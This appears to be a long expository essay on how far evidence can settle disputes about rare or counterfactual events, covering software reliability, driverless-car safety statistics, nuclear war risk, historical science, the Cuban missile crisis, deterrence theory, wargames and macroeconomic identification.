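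The other way is to have separate teams write several versions of the program and let the versions vote. Suppose each of two versions fails once in 100,000 hours. If they fail independently, both fail in the same hour once in ten billion hours, which meets the target. But if one failure in a thousand comes from a mistake that both teams made, both fail together a hundred times as often. To rule out shared mistakes at that level, testers would have to run the two versions together for hundreds of millions of hours. Butler and Finelli conclude that experiments cannot justify assuming independence at such low failure rates, and that the arguments for assuming it without experiments are too weak.

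They do allow an exception for systems that receive inputs rarely. If a system receives one input a day and a computer can test an input in a tenth of a second, the expected testing time falls to about 16 months. This doesn't directly help with flight controls, which process ten or more inputs a second. A million simulated copies running in modern data centres would get through ten billion hours in about 14 months. But the result would apply to real flights only if the simulated inputs resembled real ones, including conditions so rare that no aircraft has met them, so the dispute would then be about the simulation instead of the software.

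These obstacles apply to extreme targets. If one failure in 10,000 hours is acceptable, ten copies can demonstrate that rate in about four months. Littlewood, in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, similarly finds that engineers can scientifically justify only "relatively modest" levels of reliability. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, is somewhat more hopeful, arguing that quantification is possible in at least one meaningful case, though he doubts that it is practical in every case. He also argues that engineers who merely follow a standard may miss chances to reduce risk.

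### How many miles make a car safe

Driverless cars are a useful contrast, because a fleet that was far too small to measure injury rates ten years ago is now large enough. In 2016, Kalra and Paddock asked in *Driving to Safety*, a RAND Corporation study, how many miles such cars would have to drive to prove their safety. Americans drive nearly 3 trillion miles a year, and 32,719 people died on their roads in 2013, or 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles.

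By the rule of three, a fleet could show with 95% confidence that it was no deadlier than human drivers if it drove 275 million miles without a death. Measuring its death rate to within 20% would take about 96 deaths and, if the cars were as deadly as people, 8.8 billion miles. To show that the cars are better than people, rather than just as good, Kalra and Paddock used

$$n = \lambda_1\left(\frac{z_{\alpha}+z_{\beta}}{\lambda_0-\lambda_1}\right)^2,$$

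where $\lambda_0$ is the human death rate per mile, $\lambda_1$ is the cars' true rate, and the two $z$ values set the risks of a false positive and a false negative. If the cars are 20% safer, an 80% chance of demonstrating it at 95% confidence takes 11 billion miles. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need about 500 years. If the cars are only 5% safer, the distance rises to 215 billion miles, because the difference in the denominator is squared.

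Injuries are much more common than deaths, so they are easier to study. Human drivers have 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, and showing that self-driving cars have a 20% lower rate takes 161 million miles of driving. When Kalra and Paddock wrote, Google's fleet of 55 cars had driven 1.3 million miles autonomously.

Waymo, which owns the successor to that fleet, reports over 270 million driverless miles in five metropolitan areas by the end of June 2026, with 82% fewer injury-causing crashes than human drivers would have had. El Español's *Waymo suma 50 millones de millas autónomas cada trimestre* (2026) gives the rates as 0.67 per million miles for Waymo and 3.77 for human drivers. At those rates, Waymo had about 180 such crashes over a distance in which human drivers would have had over 1,000, and chance can't plausibly explain so large a gap.

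The rate for human drivers is still open to argument. Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles* explains that Waymo derives it from police reports and applies a 32% correction for injury crashes that drivers never report. Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) relays the objection that the comparison sets new cars full of sensors against an average that includes old cars and distracted drivers, so it may mostly show the value of automatic emergency braking. This is a fair objection to the claim that the software drives better than an attentive person in a modern car, but a weaker one to the claim that the cars cause fewer injuries than the traffic they replace, because the benchmark would have to be more than five times too high to erase the difference. The insurers' research institute IIHS made its own comparison,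 covering 50 million miles from 2021 to 2024. Clubic reports that the institute found 81% fewer injury crashes per mile, although in Austin the cars had slightly more crashes overall than people did.

Clubic notes that the company has not driven enough miles to analyse fatal crashes separately. At the national rate for human drivers, about three deaths would be expected in 271 million miles. At the current pace of about 200 million miles a year, reaching 11 billion miles would take more than fifty years. But if the cars halve the death rate, the formula requires only about 1.1 billion miles, which the fleet would reach in late 2030. This figure is rough because the formula works poorly with so few deaths.

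### When deployment does the testing

Doubling the number of copies in use halves the expected wait for a rare failure. The table below uses the rule of three to show how long each system in the cases so far would have to run without a failure to support its claimed failure rate at 95% confidence.

| Claimed rate | In service | Time without a failure |
|---|---|---|
| 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles | 100 test cars | 12.5 years |
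| 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles | The 2026 fleet, at 200 million miles a year | 1.4 years |
| 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles | All US driving, at 3 trillion miles a year | 48 minutes |
| 1 software failure per 10 billion hours | 10,000 copies running nonstop | About 340 years |
| 1 catastrophe per 10 million reactor-years | 1,000 reactors | 30,000 years |

If driverless cars did all of America's driving, the 11-billion-mile test would take a day and a half. With 1% of the driving, it would take about four and a half months. Mass deployment therefore makes a test practical when all the copies together would fail at least a few times before the decision is due, or about a hundred times for fine comparisons. Cars can produce enough failures in time, but ten thousand copies of flight software can't.

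Demonstrating a 20% improvement takes about 100 deaths whether the fleet has a hundred cars or a hundred million, though a larger fleet reaches that number sooner. The public are also the test subjects, and the result is known only after the product is on the road. Kalra and Paddock therefore call it impossible to prove the cars' safety by test-driving before release, and recommend pilot studies along with regulations that change as evidence comes in. This approach would make little sense for a failure that society can't let happen even once.

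The cars also have to stay the same for long enough to be tested. A major software update arguably makes a car a new driver, and Kalra and Paddock warn that verifying a change in performance itself takes many millions of miles. Human driving changes too, and its death rate fell from 1.73 per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013.

In a later essay, *Science and Its Limits*, Weinberg suggests that the boundary between science and trans-science may recede towards rarer events as science advances (section *The Attack on Science from the Sociology of Knowledge*, 1986). The boundary has receded a long way in ten years for driving injuries, but it moves much more slowly for events that can happen only to the world as a whole.

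### Eighty years without a nuclear war

Suppose Alice thinks that the chance of a nuclear war is 0.1% a year, and Bob thinks that it is 1%. The difference matters a great deal, since over a century Alice's figure implies about a 10% chance of war and Bob's a 63% chance. Roughly 80 years have passed since 1945 without one. (Whether deterrence kept them quiet is a separate dispute, about causes.) The likelihood ratio in Alice's favour is

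$$\left(\frac{0.999}{0.99}\right)^{80} \approx 2.1.$$

If Alice had started out 80% sure of the lower figure and Bob 20% sure, the record of the whole nuclear age would have moved her to 89% and him to 34%. Bob would still think the lower figure was probably wrong.

Each further quiet year multiplies the ratio by only about 1.009, so it would take some 330 quiet years in total to reach 20 to 1. Even on Alice's figure, though, there is a chance of war in that time, and a war would count heavily against her. The sample-size rule takes this into account. With the lower rate true, the average gain per year is

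$$D = 0.999\ln\frac{0.999}{0.99} + 0.001\ln\frac{0.001}{0.01} \approx 0.0067,$$

and dividing $\ln 20$ by this gives roughly 450 years.

A war would not settle the matter either. A war in any given year is ten times as likely under Bob's figure as under Alice's, so one that came after 80 quiet years would leave the evidence at about 5 to 1 in his favour. All of this assumes a constant yearly risk, which neither of them would accept for long, given how much weapons and governments have changed since 1945. If the risk varies from one decade to the next, there is even less evidence about the current risk.

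### How long a peace has to last

Counting ordinary wars gives more data, but perhaps not enough. Many scholars believe that the world became more peaceful after the Second World War. Clauset (2019), in *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars*, tested this "long peace" against a simple model in which nothing changed. In the model, wars between states break out at random at a constant rate, and their sizes follow a power law, meaning that most are small and a few are enormous. The timing and sizes of the 95 such wars recorded from 1823 to 2003 are consistent with the model.

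Clauset called a war large if it was in the top quarter by size, with at least 26,625 battle deaths. There were 19 between 1823 and 1939, or one every 6.2 years, and 5 between 1940 and 2003, or one every 12.8 years. He then simulated many alternative histories by keeping each war's start date and drawing its size at random from the historical sizes. About 62% of these histories contained a stretch at least as long and as peaceful as the one after 1940, even though the chance that a war would be large never changed.

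The 62% figure depends on letting the quiet stretch fall anywhere in the record. If someone had named the years 1940 to 2003 in advance, the chance that five or fewer of the 24 large wars would fall within them at a constant rate would be only about 10%. Clauset's choice is reasonable, because people began to talk about a long peace only after it had gone on for some time. Still, the two figures would give a reader rather different impressions of the same five wars.

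Fagan, Knight and colleagues (2019), in *Changepoint analysis of historical battle deaths*, came to a different conclusion. They used an algorithm that divides a list of wars into periods with different distributions of sizes, without being given any dates in advance. With a penalty for each extra division to avoid finding too many, it found changes around 1910 and 1950, on either side of the world wars, and also in the 1830s and around 1994. These results held whether they counted deaths in absolute numbers or relative to world population, which matters because Clauset argues that dividing by a growing population nearly always produces an apparent decline.

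The two results conflict less than they appear to. Fagan and colleagues included civil and colonial wars and used dates only to put the wars in order, so their method detects changes in how deadly wars are but not in how often they start. This kind of analysis is also difficult. When they tried combinations of standard methods on simulated data with one known change, most failed to find exactly one. The data are uncertain too. Common estimates of deaths in China's Taiping rebellion run to 20 or 30 million, while one of their datasets records about 111,000, counting only battle deaths in the later phase.

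More years of peace would eventually help. By the sample-size rule, it would take about 113 years on average to distinguish a rate of one large war every 12.8 years from one every 6.2 years, even if both rates were known exactly. In Clauset's simulations, which extend the post-war pattern beyond 2003, the pattern would take about another hundred years to become statistically significant. A University of Colorado Boulder news release (2018) gives 100 to 140 years. Even with no large wars after 2003, the wait would have been only a few decades shorter, and that possibility ended with Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022.

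## Historical causes and strategic choices

Counting wars can show roughly how often they start, but historians and strategists usually argue about a particular war or crisis. Their arguments mix two kinds of claim. "Soviet forces in Cuba had short-range nuclear weapons in October 1962" is about what happened. "An American invasion that month would have started a nuclear war" is a *counterfactual*, a claim about what would have happened had something been different. No one can rerun 1962, so no experiment can test either claim. Researchers have still settled the claim about the weapons, at very little cost, but not the one about the war.

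### Smoking guns

In *Methodological and Epistemic Differences between Historical Science and Experimental Science* (2002), the philosopher Carol Cleland argues that historical scientists do test their hypotheses, but differently from experimental scientists. She quotes and disagrees with Henry Gee, an editor at *Nature*, who wrote that hypotheses about the past "can never be tested by experiment, and so they are unscientific". In her account, historical scientists start from puzzling traces, propose rival explanations, and then search for a "smoking gun", a further trace that one explanation accounts for much better than the others.

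Her main example is the extinction of the dinosaurs. Before 1980 the proposed causes included disease, climate change, volcanoes and an asteroid. Luis and Walter Alvarez then found about ten parts per billion of iridium, some thirty times the usual level, in the thin layer of rock that marks the extinction. Only volcanoes or an asteroid could plausibly have put so much there. In 1984 other researchers reported shocked quartz in the same layer. Geologists soon established that volcanoes don't produce this kind of quartz, which occurs on Earth only in impact craters and at nuclear explosion sites. The iridium and quartz together convinced most geologists that an asteroid had struck. They later found a crater of the right age in Mexico. Before that, they had generally agreed that failing to find one would be only weak evidence against an impact, since the crater could have vanished under the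 ocean floor.

Cleland thinks that this kind of success has a physical basis, which the philosopher David Lewis called the asymmetry of overdetermination. An event usually has many scattered effects, and a small sample of them is enough to infer that it occurred. A burglar can prevent all the traces of a break-in by deciding not to commit it. Once he has broken the window, he must remove each splinter of glass, footprint and flake of skin, and a detective needs only a few that he missed. Cleland grants that some traces may be too small or scattered for anyone to decode, that a smoking gun only shows which of the explanations people have thought of is best, and that a later discovery can overturn that explanation.

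Cleland is less impressed than Gee by single experiments. In 1976 the Viking landers fed a radioactive nutrient solution to Martian soil, and the soil gave off radioactive gas, as soil containing microbes would. Heating a sample to 160°C for three hours stopped the reaction, which also pointed to life. But a second dose of nutrients produced no new burst of gas, and some of the gas already released began to disappear. Nobody had expected this, and the landers could not run further tests. When Cleland wrote, two of the original investigators still maintained that they had found life, though most of their colleagues disagreed. In her account, good experimental work is a series of tests in which each responds to the surprises of the last. An AI debate that allows the judge only one nominated experiment could likewise end with a puzzling result and no way to investigate it.

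Palaeontologists could accept that the asteroid had struck and still doubt that it killed the dinosaurs, because the fossil record was too coarse to distinguish a sudden worldwide extinction from one spread over as much as half a million years. Peter Ward's study of ammonites, shelled sea animals with a much fuller fossil record, persuaded many of them. Evidence of the impact, such as shocked quartz, has little bearing on the further question of whether the dinosaurs would have survived if the asteroid had missed.

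### When the traces are gone

Derek Turner, a philosopher at Connecticut College, replied in *Local Underdetermination in Historical Science* (2005) that scientists may be unable to choose between rival accounts of an event even when it has left plenty of traces. Some processes destroy information. A ball released anywhere on the rim of a bowl comes to rest at the bottom, so its final position doesn't show where it started. Turner's example was the colour of the dinosaurs, which he predicted scientists would probably never know.

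He lost that bet within a few years. Jakob Vinther, then a graduate student working on squid ink, thought that melanosomes, the tiny pigment sacs in feathers and skin, might survive in fossils. He told The Scientist, in *Debate on Dinosaur Colors Persists After 15 Years*, that his supervisor's first reaction was along the lines of "Yeah, right, whatever". But the shape of a melanosome indicates its pigment, and by 2010 a team had reported reddish-brown stripes on the tail of a small feathered dinosaur called *Sinosauropteryx*. The method has also been disputed. NC State's *True Colors* (2015) raises the question of how anyone knows that the structures are melanosomes and not impressions left by microbes. One team concluded from melanosomes that *Archaeopteryx* had black wing feathers, while another used X-rays to map the pigment across a whole feather and found it light with dark edges.

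Turner's *A second look at the colors of the dinosaurs* (2015) frankly examines the mistake. He distinguishes betting that existing methods won't answer a question, a bet he would have won, from betting that no future method will. The second bet is much riskier, though he thinks it is sometimes safe. For example, nobody will ever learn the exact number of tyrannosaurs alive just before the asteroid struck, because so few animals became fossils that the record doesn't contain the answer. He also denies that one spectacular success justifies general optimism, since each answer tends to raise finer questions. For instance, scientists who know the colour of an adult *Sinosauropteryx* can then ask what colour the hatchlings were.

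Adrian Currie, in *Rock, Bone, and Ruin* (2018), is more hopeful. He calls historical scientists "methodological omnivores" because they supplement whatever traces they have with analogies to living species, models and simulations. For example, Marshall and colleagues (2021), in *Absolute abundance and preservation rate of Tyrannosaurus rex*, used the relation between body size and population density in living animals to estimate that about 20,000 adult tyrannosaurs were alive at a typical time. Their range ran from 1,300 to 328,000, so Turner's exact number is still unknown, but there is now a rough estimate where there was none before. The review of Currie's book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews accepts that pessimists have overlooked such evidence, but objects that experimenters can use models and analogies too, so historical scientists remain at a disadvantage.

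The disagreement is now rather small. Turner now thinks that how much of the past survives is an empirical question that no general argument can answer. Currie, in *Stepping Forwards by Looking Back* (2020), finds agnosticism about scientists' prospects more plausible when data are scarce. A debater who claims that nobody can find out what happened therefore has to argue from the particular record: what it once contained, what has destroyed it, and which methods people have tried.

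### The warheads in Cuba

The record of the Cuban missile crisis is unusual because much of it lay intact in archives that most people could not enter. In October 1962 the United States discovered that the Soviet Union was installing nuclear missiles in Cuba that could reach American cities. President Kennedy announced a naval quarantine on October 22, and on October 28 the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, promised to withdraw the missiles.

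American planners assumed that the warheads for these missiles were on the island. They discounted the possibility that tactical warheads, which an army fires at nearby troops, were there too, although photographs taken on October 25 showed launchers that could carry them. At a conference in Havana in January 1992, the retired Soviet general Anatoly Gribkov said that nine short-range rockets with nuclear warheads had been on the island, and that the Soviet commander had been authorised to use them against an invasion. Robert McNamara, Kennedy's defence secretary, put the chance that the United States would have answered such an attack with nuclear weapons at "99%" (Los Angeles Times, 1992).

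Mark Kramer of Brown University doubted Gribkov's testimony in a letter to The New York Review of Books that spring. He pointed out that Gribkov had produced no documents, and that in the early 1960s the Soviet Union did not yet keep tactical warheads even in Eastern Europe. The historian Arthur Schlesinger, who had reported the testimony, asked in reply why Gribkov would lie thirty years later, and noted that none of the Cubans at the conference had contradicted the general.

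Documents have since settled that part of the argument. Gribkov was right that tactical nuclear weapons were in Cuba, but his figure was far too low. The National Security Archive (2013), a research institute at George Washington University, lists 98 tactical warheads: 80 for cruise missiles, 12 for short-range Luna rockets and 6 bombs for aircraft. The cruise missiles appear in the original Soviet plan, Malinovsky and Zakharov's *Memorandum on Deployment of Soviet Forces to Cuba* (1962), which provides for 16 launchers with five nuclear warheads each. Soviet warheads were on the island for 59 days, and American intelligence detected none of them.

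Getting this answer cost little compared with any experiment, requiring only conferences, translators and the cooperation of some retired officers. But it came thirty years too late for Kennedy, who could not have obtained it at the time however much he spent. Khrushchev's envoy Anastas Mikoyan assured Fidel Castro that even inspectors on the ground would find it practically impossible to locate the warheads.

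There has been less progress on the claim that the commander was free to use the tactical nuclear weapons. In September 1962 Soviet officers drafted an order allowing their use if contact with Moscow was lost, but the defence minister never signed it. Gribkov and other veterans said that commanders received the same instruction orally. On October 22 Moscow told its forces to prepare to repel an invasion without the nuclear weapons, and on October 27 it categorically forbade their use without an order from Moscow. *Warsaw Pact*, an essay on the lessons of the crisis, concludes that the commander, Issa Pliev, never had the authority during the crisis. The National Security Archive takes the October 27 ban as indirect evidence that officers had thought they could use the weapons, since Moscow was evidently worried. It infers that they would very probably have fired tactical weapons in the first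 salvo. The ban does support that reading, but it is also a direct order not to fire, and a cautious government might have sent it whatever the officers believed.

An invasion would have led to nuclear war only through several further steps. Pliev, or someone under him, would have had to fire, perhaps against orders and perhaps with his communications cut. The United States would then have had to reply with nuclear weapons, and the Soviet Union to retaliate. McNamara's 99% covers only the American reply, and it is his estimate, three decades later, of what a president who had since died would have done. Khrushchev's known letters and memoirs suggest he was very reluctant to use nuclear weapons. In The Christian Science Monitor's *Fidel Castro was pushing for nuclear annihilation of the US*, he recalls responding "This is insane" to a cable in which Castro urged a nuclear strike if the Americans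 invaded.

The discovery of the warheads still matters a great deal for the counterfactual. Suppose that before 1992 Alice and Bob both gave a 5% chance that tactical warheads were in Cuba. Alice thinks that, if they were, an invasion would have had a 50% chance of setting them off. Bob, who trusts the ban, says 10%. Both accept McNamara's figure for the American reply. Ignoring other routes to nuclear war, Alice put the chance that an invasion would have brought such a reply at 2.5%, and Bob at 0.5%. When they learn that the warheads were there, her estimate rises to about 50% and his to about 10%. Both now think an invasion would have been far more dangerous than they had supposed, but the gap between them has grown from 2 percentage points to 40, because the documents settled only the question on which they already agreed.

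More documents, such as a reliable record of what Pliev's officers heard before they sailed, might narrow the gap but can't close it. Cleland's argument depends on events having effects, and an invasion that never took place had none. The surviving evidence is about the starting conditions, such as where the warheads were and what orders were in force. To infer an outcome from those conditions, one needs to know how commanders in that position generally behave, and no commander has ever been in it.

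How close the world came to war also depends on whether Kennedy would have invaded. According to *Gaps in the Cuban Missile Crisis Story*, McNamara and two other advisers later argued that he would never have ordered an air strike or an invasion. If they are right, the warheads made an invasion more dangerous but not more likely.

### Why strategies are hard to test

While the archives stayed closed, "political science models rushed in where angels feared to tread", as the CWIHP Bulletin (2024), a publication on Cold War history, puts it. A model of deterrence makes claims about crises in general, so in principle scholars could test it on many crises. In strategic disputes about nuclear weapons, such testing has settled little.

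One reason is that there are very few cases. Nine states have nuclear weapons today, which makes 36 pairs, but most pairs, such as Britain and France, have no quarrel that anyone expects to end in war. The cases also influence each other. Indian and Pakistani leaders have studied the Cuban missile crisis, and the United States has pressured both governments during their confrontations, so a peaceful outcome in South Asia is not fully independent of the peaceful outcome in 1962.

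Opponents also prepare for strategies they have seen succeed, whereas diseases adapt to treatments slowly or not at all. After a slow mobilisation against Pakistan in 2001 and 2002, the Indian army worked on plans for quick, limited attacks that would stay below the level at which Pakistan might use nuclear weapons. Pakistan then developed a short-range nuclear missile, the Nasr, to deter such attacks. Evidence about how Pakistan responded to India before the Nasr is therefore a poor guide to how it would respond now.

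Secrecy makes the remaining cases unreliable as tests. Scholars need to know what each side had and what it believed, and governments conceal both. Anyone who studied the Cuban missile crisis before 1992 had the wrong list of weapons, because the 98 tactical warheads in Cuba were still secret. Counting those warheads as a deterrent would also be a mistake, because they cannot have deterred Kennedy when he didn't know about them.

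### Waltz and Sagan

All four difficulties affect the best-known dispute in the field, over whether the spread of nuclear weapons makes war less likely. Kenneth Waltz argued that it does in *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons: More May Be Better* (1981). Scott Sagan argued against this in a book they wrote together, *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons: A Debate* (1995).

Waltz assumes that governments want to survive and can recognise an obvious danger to their survival, such as nuclear retaliation. An attacker would have to be confident of destroying every enemy weapon, so even a small arsenal deters if some of it might survive. He sees no reason why newer nuclear powers should respond to these incentives differently from Washington and Moscow. He therefore expects a slow spread of nuclear weapons to make war rarer.

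Sagan doubts that governments are the right actors to consider, because military organisations look after the weapons and have their own routines, blind spots and interests. Officers may favour striking a rival before it finishes its first bomb. They may leave missiles where an enemy can easily find them because moving them is inconvenient. A complicated system of weapons and alarms will also eventually have an accident. Sagan expects these problems to be worse in states where civilians have little control over the military.

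Waltz and Sagan rely on different evidence. Waltz cites what states have done, above all the absence of any full-scale war between nuclear powers. Sagan examines how the organisations that handle nuclear weapons operate. *The Limits of Safety* (1993) describes how, at the height of the Cuban crisis, the crew at Vandenberg Air Force Base in California launched a long-range missile in a previously scheduled test while the air force was arming other missiles at the same base. Waltz could accept every such account and reply that none of these incidents led to war.

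In 1999, a year after both countries had tested nuclear weapons, India and Pakistan fought in the mountains around Kargil. Waltz emphasizes that the fighting stayed limited and that India did not send its troops across the line dividing Kashmir, while Sagan emphasizes that Pakistan's army started a war that, under Waltz's theory, it had every reason to avoid. In May 2025 the two countries exchanged missile and drone strikes for four days and then agreed to a ceasefire, and supporters of either view can cite that conflict too.

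Statistics haven't separated them either. Bell and Miller (2015), in *Questioning the Effect of Nuclear Weapons on Conflict*, note that earlier work implied that two nuclear-armed states were some 2.7 million times less likely to fight a war. Using methods they considered more appropriate, they found no significant difference. If a change of method can remove an effect that large, the data contain very little information about it.

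A nuclear war between two newer nuclear powers would count heavily against Waltz, but continued peace would count only slightly against Sagan, who claims that the risk is higher, not that war is certain. A more useful test would look at what has happened short of war. Sagan's theory predicts that archives in newer nuclear states will reveal many false alarms, exposed missiles and unauthorised moves, while Waltz's suggests that fear of retaliation will have made their governments careful. Documents could settle these claims, since they concern past events. But, as with the theories of consciousness, the two sides would have to agree beforehand how many near-accidents were too many. Otherwise Sagan's side could read a long list of them as evidence that luck had prevented war, and Waltz's as proof that the system tolerates mistakes.

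### Strategies with hundreds of players

When many independent actors face similar choices, researchers can test a strategy in a randomized trial, as they would a drug. *A Scientific Approach to Entrepreneurial Decision Making* (Camuffo, Cordova and colleagues, 2020) reports such a trial with 116 Italian start-ups. All the founders attended ten training sessions on getting feedback from the market and judging whether their idea was feasible. A randomly chosen group also learned to set out a theory of why the business should succeed, derive hypotheses from it and test them rigorously. The others followed their own intuitions about how to assess their ideas. Because both groups had the same amount of training, extra attention from instructors can't easily explain a difference between them.

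The researchers collected data at 16 points over about a year. Founders with the scientific training earned more and were more likely to switch to a different idea, but were no more likely to drop out early. Camuffo and colleagues interpret this as greater precision, meaning that the trained founders pursued fewer bad ideas that looked good and gave up fewer good ideas that looked bad.

A larger study, *A scientific approach to entrepreneurial decision-making: Large-scale replication and extension* (2024), covered 759 firms in four trials and revised some results from the earlier, small sample of 116. This time, trained founders were more likely to abandon their ideas, and they tended to change direction a few times, while others did so never or repeatedly. Researchers cannot correct the theory of deterrence in the same way, because they cannot add hundreds of nuclear powers to the sample.

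All four difficulties remain to some extent in business, but they were mild in these trials. Start-ups are numerous, most of them don't compete with each other, customers had no reason to counter the training, and the founders reported their results. However, the trials tested a general policy, so they can't show whether a particular founder who changed direction in the sixth month would have done better to carry on. That question is counterfactual, like the one about the invasion of Cuba.

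### What a wargame can show

When nobody can stage a conflict, the nearest thing to an experiment is a wargame, in which people play the opposing sides and umpires or rules decide what their moves achieve. Wargames are good at revealing moves that planners have overlooked. In Millennium Challenge, an American exercise in 2002, the retired general Paul Van Riper commanded the side opposing the United States. He sent orders by motorcycle messenger to avoid interception and sank 16 American warships in a sudden attack with massed missiles and small boats. The organisers refloated the fleet and continued under tighter rules. A single game was enough to find a weakness worth investigating, but it could not show how often such an attack would succeed at sea, because the software calculated the damage from assumptions about missiles and defences.

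Games can also provide evidence about the players. *Would U.S. Leaders Push the Button?* (Pauly, 2018) studied records of Cold War games played by American officials and experts, and found them reluctant to use nuclear weapons. This bears indirectly on McNamara's 99%. But an official in a game knows that no one will die, and it is hard to say whether this makes him more reckless or less. The game's designers have also decided in advance what the crisis is about and which options the players have. A game set in Cuba and designed by Americans before 1992 would probably have left out the tactical warheads.

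Language models remove one practical limit, since they can play the same crisis thousands of times. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Kenneth Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games. At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of the games. Nuclear powers have been through many crises since 1945 without using nuclear weapons, so either the scenarios were far more dangerous than most real crises or the models behave unlike real leaders. The results also depended on the rules, as GPT-5.2 was restrained in open-ended games but escalated sharply when it faced a deadline.

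*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth et al., 2024) compared the responses of models and 214 national security experts to a fictional crisis between the United States and China. The two groups broadly agreed but differed significantly in particular actions. Telling the models that the players they simulated were pacifists or aggressive sociopaths made little difference to the actions the models chose. Such a simulation is therefore a doubtful guide to a crisis whose outcome may depend on one person's temperament, as Weinberg thought it had with Khrushchev.

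Running a wargame more times measures more precisely how one model plays under those rules, but the dispute is about how governments behave, and a debater who dislikes the result can reasonably deny that the model is a guide to that. Replaying a past crisis has a further problem, because a model's training data includes history books that describe how October 1962 ended. If a debater nominates a wargame, the judge can therefore use it to settle a leaf claim about the game, such as whether a plan has an obvious counter that its planners missed, but not a leaf claim about what Pliev would have done with his communications cut.

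## Whole economies and effects over decades

Economists have far more data than students of nuclear strategy. Statistical offices publish output, price and employment figures every month or quarter, and some series go back more than a century. Yet Nakamura and Steinsson (2017), in *Identification in Macroeconomics*, point out that many of the field's main questions are the ones it started with after the Great Depression, such as how interest rates and government spending affect the economy. They attribute this to the difficulty of *identification*, which means isolating the effect of one cause in data where many things change together.

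### Low interest rates and slumps

In 2008 the Federal Reserve, the American central bank, cut interest rates sharply because house prices were falling fast and households and banks were in trouble. The economy shrank, but those problems would have hurt output whatever happened to rates, so simply comparing rates with output would wrongly suggest that low rates cause slumps.

Suppose the Fed cuts rates by two points and output then falls by 2%. Alice thinks each point adds 1% to output, so she says the economy was heading for a 4% fall and the Fed prevented half of it. Bob thinks rate cuts do nothing and the economy was heading for a 2% fall anyway. Both accounts fit the data perfectly, so the likelihood ratio between them is 1.

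Later recessions won't help if the Fed keeps responding in the same way. Let $u$ be the change in output that would have happened with steady rates, $r$ the change in rates, and $\beta$ the effect of a one-point rise. If the Fed always moves rates by $\varphi$ points for each 1% change it expects, then

$$y = \beta r + u, \qquad r = \varphi u, \qquad\text{so}\qquad y = \left(\beta + \frac{1}{\varphi}\right) r.$$

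The data on rates and output show only the sum in brackets. Alice thinks $\beta$ is −1 and $\varphi$ is one half, and Bob thinks $\beta$ is 0 and $\varphi$ is 1, so both get a sum of 1. $D$ in the sample-size rule is therefore zero, so no number of recessions is enough to settle their dispute.

A skilful central bank makes the effect of interest rates harder to measure. Nakamura and Steinsson note that the Fed employs hundreds of PhD economists to make its decisions respond as closely as possible to news about the economy. If it succeeded completely, output would stay level while rates went up and down, and rates would appear to have no effect on output.

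To decide between Alice and Bob, economists need changes in interest rates that were not responses to the economic outlook. One method, a vector autoregression, predicts rates from recent data on rates, output and prices, and treats whatever it fails to predict as if the Fed had chosen it at random. Christina and David Romer instead removed the part of each rate change that the Fed's own forecasts could explain. In a 2018 appendix to their paper, Nakamura and Steinsson report that the Romers' estimates of the peak effects on industrial production and unemployment are roughly six times larger than those from a standard vector autoregression. The two methods classify different rate changes as accidental, and it is hard to check after the fact which classification is right.

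### Why nobody tosses a coin

If a central bank set interest rates by tossing a coin, rates would no longer depend on the economic outlook. No government would allow this, because in a slump the bank would make what it believed was the wrong choice half the time. The experiment also would not quite measure the effect of normal policy, because investors would respond differently to a change they knew was random than to one they took as a sign of what the bank expected.

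Even if a government did randomize, applying a stimulus in half of all recessions, there would be too few recessions to measure its effect. If the stimulus made a recession one percentage point shallower, and the depth of recessions varied for other reasons with a standard deviation of two points, reaching a likelihood ratio of 20 would take about 96 recessions on average. The National Bureau of Economic Research, which dates American recessions, has counted 34 since 1854. Recessions in other countries would add less evidence than the same number of independent ones, because most rich countries went into recession together in 2008 and 2020.

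Economists therefore look for natural experiments, cases where policy changed for reasons unrelated to the economic outlook. Nakamura and Steinsson warn that these are rarely the experiments a policymaker needs. An interest rate change that people expect to last a month has different effects from one they expect to last for years. The effect can also depend on how much spare capacity the economy has, how governments adjust taxes, and whether people expected the change. Even a reliable estimate from one episode may therefore be a poor prediction of what happens in the next.

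### Quantitative easing

In *quantitative easing* (QE), a central bank creates money to buy large amounts of government bonds and other assets. Central banks turned to it after the 2008 crisis, when short-term interest rates were close to zero and could not fall much further. The purchases are meant to lower long-term rates and so encourage spending. Economists still dispute how much they raised output and prices.

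Irving and colleagues use this question in their 2018 paper on AI debate. Their example of an answer too long to show to a judge is a "100 page summary of the effectiveness of quantitative easing". Each debater would commit to a whole report at the start and then reveal only the parts relevant to the argument, which solves the problem of length. But suppose Alice claims in her report that a certain programme raised output by 1.5%, and Bob challenges that sentence. The figure depends on what output would have been if the central bank had bought nothing, which neither debater can reveal.

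The judge might instead ask what experts have found. Fabo, Jančoková and colleagues (2021), in *Fifty shades of QE*, collected 54 studies of the effects on output or prices in the United States, the United Kingdom and the euro area. The studies, which appeared between 2010 and 2018, had 116 different authors. Many of them examined the same few programmes, so 54 studies are much less evidence than 54 experiments would be. For each study, Fabo and colleagues recorded

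$$\frac{Y-\hat{Y}}{\hat{Y}},$$

where $Y$ is actual output or the price level and $\hat{Y}$ is the study's estimate of what it would have been without the purchases. They then compared studies that had at least one author at a central bank with studies that had none.

| Average estimated effect (median in brackets) | With a central-bank author | Without one |
|---|---|---|
| Output, at its peak | 1.75% (1.53%) | 1.00% (1.00%) |
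| Output, at the end of the period studied | 1.06% (0.42%) | 0.48% (0.05%) |
| Prices, at their peak | 1.79% (1.17%) | 0.54% (0.40%) |
| Prices, at the end of the period studied | 1.35% (0.82%) | −0.21% (0.14%) |

Of the studies that assessed statistical significance for output, every central-bank study found a significant effect, compared with half of the others. The central-bank abstracts also used more favourable adjectives.

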